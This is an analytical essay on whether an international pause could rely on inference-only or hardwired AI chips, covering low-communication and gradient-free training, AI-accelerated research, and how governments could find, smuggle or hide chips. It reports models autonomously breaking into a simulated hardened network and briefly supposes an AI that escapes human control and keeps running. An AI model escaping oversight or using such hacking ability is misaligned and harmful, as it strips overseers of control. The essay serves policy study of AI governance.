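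An off-switch would also give great power to whoever holds the signing keys. If they lost the keys, every chip would stop permanently, and a thief who stole them could unlock every chip. Petrie suggests keeping several backups and requiring a number of independent parties to approve each licence, which would let the countries in an agreement share control. The design has not been built. For existing chips, Petrie has proposed a weaker version that relies on firmware and the chip's existing security hardware. A skilled attacker could defeat that version by breaking it at a single point.

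### Training methods that weaken these limits

Most of these limits depend on developers continuing to train models in roughly the way they do now. Researchers have good commercial reasons to find methods that need less communication, less memory or simpler chips, and each such method would make inference-only chips somewhat more useful for training.

Low-communication training is the most advanced way to train with limited bandwidth between chips. In DiLoCo, each group of chips trains alone for many steps, and the groups exchange results only occasionally. When MIRI tried this with an 8-billion-parameter model and 500 steps between exchanges, total traffic fell from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. The training was still easily detectable through monitoring because each exchange produced a burst of 150 to 200 megabytes per second. A hard cap of one megabyte per second would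 have slowed this small run severely but not prevented it, since sending 100 gigabytes would take 28 hours.

Larger runs have succeeded over the internet. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, with 10 billion parameters, on machines spread across three continents. In 2026 contributors connected only by the internet trained Covenant-72B, with 72 billion parameters, on about 1.1 trillion tokens. That took around 5×10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, eight times as much as INTELLECT-1 but only a thousandth of the compute used for Grok 4. Both runs used connections much faster than the proposed caps, so although they show that training doesn't need a data centre's internal network, they don't show that it could continue under a strict limit.

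Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* concludes that a much larger training run, drawing 10 gigawatts of power across 23 sites, would be feasible. The run would need a purpose-built fibre network 4,800 kilometres long, which inspectors could hardly miss. This possibility is a reason to monitor the links between data centres as well as those inside them, but it does not undermine a cap on traffic.

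Low-precision training mainly threatens limits on arithmetic and memory. DeepSeek did most of the arithmetic for training its 671-billion-parameter V3 model with 8-bit numbers. In 2025, Nvidia researchers trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens, mostly with 4-bit arithmetic, and it performed almost as well as an 8-bit version. Both teams kept the most sensitive steps at higher precision. A chip with only 4-bit arithmetic would still be a poor choice for training a frontier model, but the safety margin is much smaller than when training needed 16 bits throughout.

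Some training methods do not calculate gradients. They make many slightly different copies of a model, run each one on a task, and shift the weights towards the copies that scored best. This needs little more than inference, so it avoids most of the extra memory that training usually needs, and each copy only has to send back its score. In 2023 researchers at Princeton adapted models with up to 66 billion parameters in this general way, using no more memory than it takes to run them. In 2025 another team used such a method to improve the reasoning of models with up to 8 billion parameters.

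Those teams started with models that others had trained in the usual way. Training from scratch without gradients is far less efficient, and researchers have managed it only with very small language models. Gradient-free methods are therefore a more immediate threat to a rule against improving existing models than to a rule against training new ones. An approved model on a programmable inference chip might slowly gain skills this way, even if nobody could use the chip to create a new frontier model.

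Most of the computation in reinforcement learning is inference, so it presents a similar problem. Prime Intellect trained the 32-billion-parameter INTELLECT-2 this way in 2025, with computers around the world producing attempts at tasks and a central group of chips updating the weights. MIRI accepts that traffic limits work mainly against pretraining and may fail against reinforcement learning or methods that change only a small fraction of the weights. Inference-only chips could therefore do much of the computation for a secret project with a modest number of old training chips.

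### Weights fixed in the circuit

All these methods have to change a model's weights, so a chip with permanent weights offers much stronger protection. Taalas, now part of AMD, makes all but two of a chip's roughly 100 layers in advance, then patterns the last two to set the weights of the model the customer wants. Turing Post reports that TSMC takes about two months to finish a chip for a particular model. The owner has to buy a different chip to run a different model.

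Taalas's first chip contains Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. Bajic, who runs Taalas, says in *The path to ubiquitous AI* that the chip writes about 17,000 tokens per second for each user, nearly ten times as fast as the best alternative, and uses a tenth of the power. These are the company's own figures, for a model far below the frontier. Still, it makes sense that the chip is fast, because it does not have to fetch the weights from separate memory.

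Larger models are harder because they must be split across many chips. Bajic told The Next Platform (2026) that the current design holds 8 billion parameters and the next could hold up to 20 billion. At 20 billion per chip, a model with a trillion parameters would take 50 chips, and one with 6 trillion would take 300. Each chip would need its own version of the two custom layers because it would hold a different part of the model. Taalas planned to have a frontier model running on its second design this winter, which would be the first real test of the method at that scale.

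The customer also has to keep the same model for about a year to justify the cost of a hardwired chip. Most companies would find that hard while better models appear every few months. During a pause, the best legal model might stay the same for years, which would remove the main commercial disadvantage of hardwired chips. Existing processors can't be converted into hardwired chips, so owners would have to replace them.

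Even Taalas's chip is not completely fixed, because it has some writable memory for conversations and for adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that adjust the model's behaviour. An adapter could correct a flaw in an approved model without new hardware, but it could also remove the model's safeguards or add a skill that regulators did not want. Designers could leave adapters out, or make the chip accept only those that an authority has signed. Requiring signatures would bring back a key that someone could steal or misuse, although an adapter can change a model much less than full retraining can.

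Hardwired chips would also make the factories easier to inspect. According to Bajic, Taalas's design needs neither high-bandwidth memory nor advanced packaging, both of which today's training chips depend on. If every legal AI chip worked this way, governments could ban the supply of high-bandwidth memory to AI chip makers, and inspectors could treat any delivery as a violation. If governments also allowed programmable inference chips with this memory, inspectors would have to examine each design. AMD (2026) plans to combine Taalas's technology with its own graphics processors, which can train models, so companies are unlikely to build purely hardwired systems unless governments require them.

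## Does ending training stop dangerous progress?

A finished model can do more when it runs for longer, works in a larger team, has better tools or helps with AI research. Inference-only chips would allow all of this, so a world that can only run today's models could still be more dangerous in the tenth year of a pause than in the first. This weakens the case for a hardwired pause, whose supporters assume that the danger comes from training new models.

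### Longer reasoning and larger teams

A language model can use more computing on a question by writing out intermediate steps before it answers, or by making many separate attempts. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, 100 independent attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one correct solution, and 500 have a 99% chance. Somebody must still be able to recognise the correct solution. In 2024, researchers at Stanford and elsewhere gave an open model a set of real software bugs, and it fixed 15.9% of them with one attempt each. With the same weights and 250 attempts per bug, at least one attempt succeeded for 56% of the bugs.

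Gains like this depend on checking the answers. Software often comes with tests that a computer can run, but nobody can quickly test a theory of alignment. More attempts also don't help with a problem the model never solves.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compares reasoning models, which write long chains of thought, with other models. On three of four measures, reasoning models brought a one-off jump in performance and then improved about two to three times as fast as the others. Developers had trained them to reason at length using reinforcement learning, so much of that gain required training as well as inference. A pause would leave existing reasoning models available but prevent developers from training better ones.

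The supply of inference could still grow enormously, because a hardwired pause doesn't limit the number of inference-only chips. Companies could use them to run larger teams of agents that divide up long projects and check one another's work. Copies of one model tend to have the same blind spots, so a team of a thousand would be less than a thousand times as capable as one copy. Governments could also cap the number of chips, as Plan A* would, but chip makers would then have less reason to accept the pause.

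### Better tools around a fixed model

A model's tools include web search, a computer on which it can run code, and software that divides work among agents. In 2024, researchers at Princeton gave GPT-4 Turbo a program for searching, editing and testing code. The model solved 12.5% of a set of real programming problems, compared with 1.3% when it received relevant files and wrote an answer. A frozen model cannot learn from experience by changing its weights, but tools can partly make up for this by letting it write notes on what worked and read them before the next task.

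No chip design can prevent developers from building better tools for an existing model, because most tools are ordinary software on ordinary computers. The gains from better tools probably get smaller the longer developers work with the same model, but nobody has tested this by keeping a frontier model fixed for ten years.

### Danger from models that already exist

Some existing models may be able to do serious harm without any improvement. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the institute's hacking test on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the network with the security firm SpecterOps.

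OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 runs, taking a median of 15.4 hours and costing a median of $168. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, but took a median of 42.6 hours and cost a median of $429. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. The successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier tests.

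A real attack would be harder in some ways. In the test, the models ran without their usual safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. Even so, $168 is very little for a break-in that AISI had not expected models to manage until much later.

Ending training would not remove this ability. OpenAI had already launched GPT-6.2 Astra when AISI published its results, and anyone who stole the weights could run a copy on a few chips. Governments could leave the model off the approved list for new chips, but older chips could run it until inspectors collected or modified them.

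The same results support a ban on training. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's earlier simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended network. By November, newer models could break into a hardened one. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures suggest that this improvement came from new models rather than running an old one more often, although better tools or a larger budget might have taken Sol further. A pause in April would probably have delayed the ability to break into hardened networks, even if models could still attack weakly defended ones.

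### Reinforcement learning without the last step

In each cycle of reinforcement learning, only the weight update requires more than inference. The model uses inference to attempt tasks, and scoring the attempts is also inference if the grader is another model. In the update, software calculates how each weight should change, and the developer loads the new weights for the next round.

Inference can take up most of the computing because developers discard many of the attempts a model generates. Training on an attempt takes about three times as much arithmetic as generating it. But if developers keep only one attempt in ten, generation takes ten units of arithmetic for every three spent on training, or about 77% of the total. Inference takes an even larger share of chip time, because memory speed limits how fast a chip can generate text.

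During a pause, a company could use legal inference-only chips to produce and grade millions of solutions. But the model's weights would be fixed, so it could not learn from each batch and move on to harder problems. A secret project with old training chips could still train on the best solutions, and inspectors would have trouble recognising data meant for this purpose, because a company that solves programming problems for customers produces much the same data.

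### AI systems that do AI research

AI systems could also help people find better ways to train AI. From August to October 2026, a small team from METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, worked inside Anthropic to measure how much this was already happening. The team reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees.

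Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that, on an index of benchmark scores, Anthropic's models have improved since October 2025 at 1.9 times the rate of the previous 19 months (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers gives 1.4. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. It guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

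METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers, so outsiders cannot check it. The benchmarks consist of well-specified tasks, which are easier to automate than most research. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, though Anthropic's researchers saw signs that it might soon.

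If AI has doubled the overall rate of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than that, because progress comes from larger training runs as well as better methods (Cotra 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). If each used to contribute half, and training runs kept growing at the same rate, methods would have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, allows for a range of two to three.

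Finding better methods takes researchers' work and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes the two matter about equally, so the rate of discovery rises with the square root of each. To make discoveries two to three times as fast with the same computing power, researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast. Cotra raises this to perhaps ten times, because the easiest discoveries are made first. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times.

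Kwa (2026), also at METR, gives a more cautious estimate based on different evidence. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa infers from this that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' output, though some of Kwa's colleagues disagree even with that estimate.

Cotra's formula also gives a rough estimate of how much a hardwired pause would slow research. If researchers lost 99% of their computing for experiments, they would make discoveries at a tenth of the previous rate, because the square root of one-hundredth is one-tenth. If AI then made them ten times as productive, the rate would recover to about a third of its original level. A full recovery would take a hundredfold gain in productivity. The formula probably makes recovery look too easy, because researchers eventually have to test an idea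 on a large model to learn whether it works. But abundant inference would still undo part of the slowdown caused by removing training chips.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. However, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that Anthropic has plenty of chips for experiments and redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. We therefore can't determine from METR's public findings how much research would continue without those chips.

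### How fast methods improve

In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that the computing needed for language models to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. The central estimate amounts to almost a threefold improvement in efficiency each year.

Algorithmic progress at the leading companies may now be much faster. If a threefold yearly improvement was normal and Anthropic now finds better methods two to three times as fast, the computing it needs would fall 9- to 27-fold a year. This is only an illustration, because Epoch AI measured how well models predicted text, while METR used a broad set of benchmarks. METR saw estimates of Anthropic's algorithmic progress, but the company redacted them.

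Even the older rate would be a serious problem for a ten-year pause. If the computing needed to match Grok 4 fell threefold each year, it would drop by a factor of about 59,000 over the decade, from 5×10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to less than 10<sup>22</sup>. Sixteen H100s, few enough to escape inspection under one suggested limit, could then train such a model in about two weeks. If the pause slowed progress to a tenth of that rate, the requirement would fall only by a factor of three, and training the model in three months would still take more than 50,000 H100s.

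The answer depends heavily on how much algorithmic progress needs large experiments. One participant in the AI 2040 discussion put the share at about 90% but gave no source. In 2025, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT found some support for the idea that much of it does. They tested the main innovations of 2012 to 2023 on small models, and these accounted for less than a tenfold saving in computing power, out of an estimated total of 22,000-fold. Most of the gain they could explain came from the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Its advantage over an older design grows with the size of the training run, so an innovation of this kind is of little use to somebody with few chips.

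But researchers may not need a large training run to discover an idea that improves large training runs. When Google's researchers introduced the transformer in 2017, they trained their largest model on eight chips in three and a half days. The training took about 2×10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, which sixteen H100s could do in about an hour.

*Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* includes a reply arguing from the historical record that sudden design improvements that work with far less computing than frontier models use have been rare. The person replying would worry more about them if a pause increased the effort to find them. A hardwired pause might do so, because researchers who lost their large clusters would have a strong reason to look for methods that worked without them. They could also have millions of AI agents to help, whereas the historical record comes from a period when only people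 could do this research.

### Whether to restrict research

The commenter who favoured secrecy in the AI 2040 discussion argued that limits on data centres would not be enough, and expects researchers to discover and publish a learning method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. The commenter cites Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who thinks the important work is happening on toy models. Byrnes expects that once researchers have developed the new method, tens of thousands of people or groups will be able to train a superintelligence.

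The commenter would prefer to close the AI companies and outlaw funding AI research or training new researchers. Until governments accept that, the commenter wants penalties for sharing discoveries. The commenter argues that most advances in AI spread because their inventors gave them away, and that OpenAI and Anthropic owe their success to Google publishing the transformer. People could keep using models already in wide use, so governments could combine these restrictions with a hardwired pause.

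Plan A, which would make companies publish their methods, is nearly the opposite. Cotra (2026) explains in *Total research transparency would be nice* that outsiders could also run almost any experiment that an AI researcher can. Governments would watch the research and agree to ban what looked dangerous. They would also encourage companies to improve their models with more computing power instead of new methods, because nobody can take back a published idea. One reader noted as a drawback that a breakthrough in methods would have a much larger effect after years of adding chips.

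A hardwired pause would be less vulnerable to that problem because it would remove training chips without restricting methods. According to a list of suggestions for further work on the scenario, also called *Plan A*, a version that limits computing instead of algorithms would also be easier to enforce.

The scenario author who answered the commenter was open to restricting research if governments had the will and could limit the harm to public debate. Restrictions would be most useful against an idea that already worked on a few chips, when every month of delay in its spread would matter. They would do less to prevent independent discovery, particularly if anyone could put a thousand agents to work on the problem. Governments might therefore require approved models to refuse to help with research into more efficient training. That would avoid policing what scientists say to each other, but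 filters on models are imperfect, and much of the same research makes inference more efficient.

### An idea without the chips to train it

Supporters of a hardwired pause can reply that even a very good training method produces no model until someone runs the training, which inference-only chips will not do. This reply is strong if the method needs thousands of training-capable chips, inspectors have found nearly all such chips, and the new chips resist training as well as their designers intended. Also, many methods that look good in small experiments fail in large ones, so a researcher without a large cluster would often not know which ideas were worth stealing.

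The reply fails once methods become efficient enough to train frontier models on the chips that inspectors missed. Running at 40% of peak speed, 20,000 hidden H100s could repeat the Grok 4 training run in about two years with 2025 methods. With methods ten times as efficient, they would need about ten weeks. A tenfold gain takes about two years if methods improve threefold a year, but about 21 years at a tenth of that rate. The reply also does not apply to dangers from existing models, such as hacking by GPT-6.2 Astra or larger teams of its copies.

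How well the pause works therefore depends on how capable the models are when it begins. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. If the approved models still needed people to direct the most important research, removing training chips would probably slow progress a great deal, because people could not test their ideas at scale and their AI assistants would stop improving.

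If the models could match the best human researchers, legal chips would let a huge number of copies do research throughout the pause. The copies still couldn't run large experiments, but they could concentrate on methods that suited a small hidden cluster. If a model could already escape human control, the main danger would remain, because the pause would let that model keep running on legal chips.

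Forecasters disagree about how soon AI will reach those levels. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) discusses whether an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up its own development, will produce systems more competent than any human expert before 2029. Ege Erdil puts the chance at around 20%, and Kokotajlo at above 50%. Cotra warns that if the acceleration at Anthropic compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. A pause in 2027, as Krueger wants, could come before or after models can do AI research without human direction.

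Governments that started late could approve only older models. If the approved list stopped at GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, the new chips would not run either of the models that broke into Zero Energy. But users would lose their best systems, and AI companies would lose the products that bring in the most money. Those losses would weaken the political case for keeping inference. Governments would also have to take older chips out of use quickly to stop people from running the newer models on them.

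## What happens to the chips that already exist

A ban on making training-capable chips would not affect those already in data centres, which by the end of 2025 were enough for about a hundred Grok 4-sized training runs at once. Some people therefore doubt that a production halt would achieve much. One participant in an online discussion of a hardware pause argued that existing chips were probably enough to build AI far more capable than humans. The participant thought that stopping all processor production worldwide would delay that AI by a few years at most, multiplying the time it took by between 1.3 and 3.

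The participant gave no calculation, but the reasoning holds for a production halt on its own. Developers improve their models by using more chips and by finding better methods, and a halt stops only growth in the number of chips. If dangerous AI were three years away, the estimate implies it would arrive in about four to nine years, sooner than many supporters of a pause want.

Proponents of the hardwired pause reply that it also covers existing chips, because owners would have to convert them or hand them over. This answers the objection only if governments can find nearly all of these chips and deal with them quickly. How long the missed chips keep working also matters.

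### Finding the chips

Most AI chips should be easy to find because a few large companies bought them and keep them in enormous buildings. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, Epoch AI used public information to trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips in its count to the companies that owned them. About 1.1 million of the rest were in China, and the others belonged to smaller companies or unknown owners. The survey estimates that investigators could trace many of these too, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. But knowing who owns a chip doesn't always reveal where it is. Epoch AI had matched only 15% of the chips to particular sites, though it had looked only for the largest sites.

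Governments could find more of the existing chips by demanding sales records from Nvidia, TSMC and other suppliers. According to Astral Codex Ten, AI 2040 estimates that the United States and China could locate 98.5% of existing chips. They would find the largest data centres by their size and power use, and most of the remaining chips through customer records. That would leave 300,000 out of 20 million chips missing, 15 times as many as under Krueger's estimate of 99.9%.

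Nobody has tested either estimate, and even the total number of chips is uncertain. In April 2026, Epoch AI corrected an error that had inflated its count of the world's stock by about a million H100-equivalents, or 5%. That is more than three times the 1.5% that AI 2040 expects to stay hidden. Governments should make smaller errors because they would have the sellers' accounts, but they can't know they have found 98.5% of the chips unless they know how many there are.

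Where records are incomplete, inspectors would have to look for buildings. Satellites can reliably spot a data centre that draws more than about 10 megawatts, enough for 10,000 H100s, because it needs large cooling towers that would look odd on an ordinary building that size. In one test, an image classifier recognised every data centre above that level and missed all four below it. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning. *How to Catch a GPU* adds that even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips might escape notice if a government deliberately concealed it.

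Electricity records can reveal much smaller sites. In *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, Parshall (2026) calculates that 16 H100s and their cooling use about 26 kilowatts day and night, as much as 20 American homes. Most businesses use far less power when they are closed. In one sample of buildings that averaged more than 50 kilowatts, fewer than 1% had such steady demand, so a utility could easily identify a small cluster with its own meter.

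Utilities have already done something similar. In the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year. Parshall estimates that about 4,000 sites were involved at the peak, each using roughly as much power as 16 AI chips. The utility, BC Hydro, compared the electricity it sent down each line with what its customers' meters recorded, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80%.

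A cluster inside a factory or large office is harder to detect because it shares the building's meter. Parshall counts about 235,000 American sites that could hide 16 chips this way. But a secret training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, a fifth the size of Grok 4's, would need about 130 such clusters to finish within two years. Fewer than 3,000 random inspections a year would give a 95% chance of finding at least one. This number is realistic, since the US workplace safety agency carries out about 30,000 inspections a year. Finding one cluster might lead investigators to the others but would not guarantee that they recovered every chip.

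These methods work best when a government is looking for private cheats on its own grid. A government that is itself hiding chips could falsify the utility's figures or generate its own power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* judges that a state could probably hide clusters of 5,000 chips, because each cluster needs about 6 megawatts and many existing data centres have that much power. It therefore recommends tracking chips instead of searching for data centres. At 5,000 chips per site, AI 2040's missing 300,000 chips would fill 60 sites.

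### Smuggled chips

Records are least useful for smuggled chips, as Barnett warns. US export controls give some buyers a strong reason to hide chips, and governments have not kept track of those chips well. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, cites reports that smugglers took tens to hundreds of thousands of AI chips to China in 2024. One smuggler handled a $120 million order for servers containing 2,400 H100s. Singapore arrested three people suspected of diverting servers worth $390 million.

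Solid evidence supports part of Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled through 2025. Indictments and news investigations account for nearly 300,000, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), and the rest is an estimate of undetected smuggling. Trade figures also suggest large-scale smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

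The total has probably grown since. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that SemiAnalysis's data show more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips in China. At two kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment, that would be about 750,000 chips, or more in H100-equivalents if many were newer models.

SemiAnalysis sells much of its data to subscribers, and the part it has published is less conclusive. China reports importing 75 times as much in servers from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan reports exporting to China. But China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it first shipped them, so even legal trade through a third country creates a gap. The figures also include ordinary servers. The prices are better evidence, because servers from Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, which Nanos and colleagues say is typical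 only of AI servers. They find at least $11 billion of this trade in 2026. If each server cost $400,000 and held eight chips, that would be about 220,000 chips.

Nvidia used to dismiss reports of chip smuggling. It told the *Financial Times* that it had "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", according to Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China*. On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate hearing that he now believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips.

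Many of the chips smuggled into China probably run in commercial data centres, and if the Chinese government joined a pause, it could order their owners to declare them. But it could also leave some chips out of its own declaration, and the United States would have no reliable sales records to challenge the omission. By Epoch AI's median estimate, China could hide 300,000 H100-equivalents by concealing less than half of what smugglers had brought in by the end of 2025.

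### Converting, storing or destroying the chips

Governments could begin with the five companies that own most of the world's AI computing capacity. Until replacements arrived, those companies could keep services running on retrofitted chips and store unneeded chips in sealed warehouses guarded by inspectors from several countries. Storage would preserve some chips for safety research, or for a restart if the pause ended by agreement. But a country that abandoned the agreement could break the seals and reinstall the chips, so storage would weaken the pause's main advantage over a legal ban. Destroying chips removes that risk and is easy to verify, because inspectors can watch each chip being shredded. Neither the United States nor China would want to destroy its chips first, but they could destroy them in matching batches.

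Military sites would be harder. Barnett expects some governments to refuse to let anyone track the chips in sensitive military data centres. Rivals might settle for checking that the chips were switched off, without learning what they had been used for, but they would still need access to the building.

Governments could offer small owners and people holding smuggled chips an amnesty and, as Krueger suggested in April, pay them well above the market price. The smuggled order for 2,400 H100s came to $50,000 per chip, compared with a normal price of around $30,000 in 2025. Black-market prices would probably rise further once factories stopped making training-capable chips. Buying a million missing chips at $60,000 each would cost $60 billion. That might bring in most privately held chips, but a government with a secret project would not sell at any price.

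### How long the missing chips would last

Some supporters of hardware bans expect hidden chips to wear out. In the discussion of AI 2040, one participant argued that a secret project would struggle without new supplies because most AI chips break after about five years of use. The participant offered this as a general understanding and cited no measurements.

A chip life of about five years is closer to an accounting rule than a physical limit. Large cloud companies typically spread the cost of their servers over five or six years, partly because newer chips eventually make the old ones uneconomical. A secret project that couldn't buy newer chips wouldn't have that reason to retire its old ones. Microsoft rented out Nvidia's K80 chips from 2016 until 2023, so data-centre chips can remain useful for more than five years.

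Meta has published some of the best failure data. In 2024 it reported on 54 days of training its Llama 3.1 model with 16,384 H100s. Faulty processors interrupted the run 148 times, and faults in the chips' high-bandwidth memory interrupted it another 72 times. At that rate, about 9% of the chips would have such a fault each year. The permanent loss may be lower, because some of those chips probably worked again after a restart or repair. But the chips were fairly new, and older ones may fail more often. Nvidia began shipping the H100 only in late 2022, so nobody has seen how it performs after five years.

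The number of hidden chips that still work years into a pause depends heavily on how often they fail. Suppose that 20 million chips exist when a pause begins and that 1.5% of them, or 300,000, stay hidden. If 9% of the remaining hidden chips fail permanently each year, about 117,000 will still work after ten years. The table also shows the results for annual losses of 3%, in case engineers can repair most faults, and 18%, which corresponds to an average life of about five years.

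| Chips lost each year | Still working after 5 years | Still working after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 258,000 | 221,000 |
| 9% | 187,000 | 117,000 |
| 18% | 111,000 | 41,000 |

Even in the middle case, the surviving chips could repeat the Grok 4 training run in about four months, and better training methods would let them do more. The owner could also make the stock last longer by keeping some chips switched off as spares and reusing parts from broken servers. Wear would therefore help a pause, but governments could not rely on it to eliminate a hidden stock within ten years.

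### What a covert project could achieve

The AI Futures Project has modelled a Chinese attempt to divert chips, starting a year before the deal in AI 2040. It assumes that China runs the operation competently and the United States enforces the deal competently. In 80% of cases, China gets between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without leaving unambiguous evidence. The 1.5% in the calculation above is slightly higher than the top of that range.

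In one branch of the scenario, the covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents. The world has about 200 million at the start of 2029, roughly half of them used for AI research and development. One of the scenario's authors estimates that even a well-run project would have about one-thirtieth of the computing power the leading laboratories had before the deal, and around a 10% chance of secretly building AI better than the top human experts before 2040. According to Astral Codex Ten's summary, the modelling shows that a project with the hidden 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

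Readers questioned this because the deal in the scenario begins only about a year before superintelligence would otherwise have arrived. One asked why a covert project would need more than ten years to do one year of work. An author replied that progress depends heavily on computing power, and that Plan A slows the discovery of better methods so that a covert project has less to copy.

The 10% estimate does not transfer directly to a hardwired pause. Plan A monitors how people use legal AI models, which would make it hard for a covert team to use them for AI research. Under a hardwired pause, inspectors might check only the hardware, and the team could use as many legal chips as it could buy. But the legal models would be much weaker than the ones Plan A allows in the 2030s. The figure for a hardwired pause could therefore be higher or lower than 10%, and the AI Futures Project says it is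 still very uncertain about its own model.

A covert project would also have to stay secret for years. Parshall estimates that servers need about one hands-on repair a year for every 16 chips. A project with 300,000 chips would need about 50 repairs a day, and all of its technicians, electricians and researchers would have to keep quiet. The participant who expected chips to wear out thought spies would have a more than 70% chance of discovering such a project, and that other countries would then bomb it. The participant also thought the United States and China would know this and would be too afraid of AI to try.

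Another participant disagreed, arguing that each country could gain power by secretly going a little beyond whatever limit the two set. Fear of AI would lead them to agree on a lower limit, but it would not remove the temptation to cheat. This seems right for a government that trusts its own scientists more than its rival's. The risk of discovery is a better reason than fear of AI to expect restraint, particularly if a secret project needs dozens of sites.

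### Why the search gets harder with time

Barnett's *The Closing Window*, published in August 2026, lists several ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. They might lose track of the hardware or be unable to trust their monitoring equipment. Better methods might allow dangerous training on small clusters. Someone might build a dangerous model before any restrictions began, or countries might refuse inspections.

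The paper rates how easily governments could reverse each of these. They could fix faulty monitoring, and a country that refused inspectors could later admit them. Recovering chips that had spread around the world would be difficult. Undoing the discovery of a better method would be almost impossible, as would proving that nobody had kept a copy of a dangerous model. Barnett also argues that governments could pass a point of no return without noticing, because nobody knows how many missing chips are too many.

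The longer production continues, the more chips will stay hidden, even if inspectors can always find the same share. If 1.5% stay hidden, about 300,000 H100-equivalents would be missing from the stock at the end of 2025, and about 800,000 from the stock at the end of 2026. If output then grew another 2.5-fold in 2027, the total sold would reach about 135 million, and about 2 million of those would be hidden.

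The share of chips that inspectors can find may also fall. Barnett notes that smaller countries are quickly acquiring more AI chips, although most AI chips are still in large American data centres. More efficient chips are easier to hide. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that performance per watt improves about 1.6-fold a year, so after three more years of production a hidden cluster would need only about a quarter as much electricity for the same computing power. A country that expected a ban would also have more time to build a secret stockpile.

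A production halt would leave existing chips untouched, but it would help inspectors because the number of chips they had to find would stop growing. *How to Catch a GPU* points out that if no new chips can reach hidden sites, governments need to search for hidden capacity only once, when the agreement begins. Limiting production to inference-only chips would have a similar effect if those chips really could not train models, because losing track of them would matter much less.

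Governments could make a later search easier without committing to a pause. Barnett recommends looking for stockpiles now, enforcing export controls more strictly and encouraging small customers to rent computing power instead of buying chips, which would keep more hardware in large data centres. Governments could also require new chips to prove their location to work, but that requirement would not apply to the tens of millions of chips that companies have already sold.

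## How long the pause would hold and how fast a race could restart

Supporters of a hardwired pause expect its effects to outlast the agreement behind it. If two countries forbid frontier training but keep their chips, either can leave the agreement and start training within days, and the other has to follow or fall behind. If both have replaced those chips with ones that can't train, and their factories no longer make the old kind, a country that leaves has to manufacture training-capable chips first. This restart lag, the time between the end of the agreement and the first new frontier training run, would give diplomats a chance to repair the deal. It should also make leaving less attractive, because rivals could respond before the country that left benefited.

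How well the pause works depends mostly on how long a restart would take. If governments had dismantled the chip industry, a restart could take more than a decade. If the factories had kept running to make inference chips, it might take only six to nine months.

### How often agreements fail

In *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, a co-author of AI 2040 rounds the 48% ten-year breakdown risk that Friedman cited to about 50%. The co-author considers this a bigger danger than a covert project overtaking the deal, which they give about a 20% chance. If the risk of breakdown were the same every year, 48% over ten years would mean about 6% a year, and an agreement would have only a 27% chance of lasting 20 years. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* argues more strongly against a complete pause, saying that it would almost certainly fall apart within years or decades and that the race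 might then resume in worse conditions.

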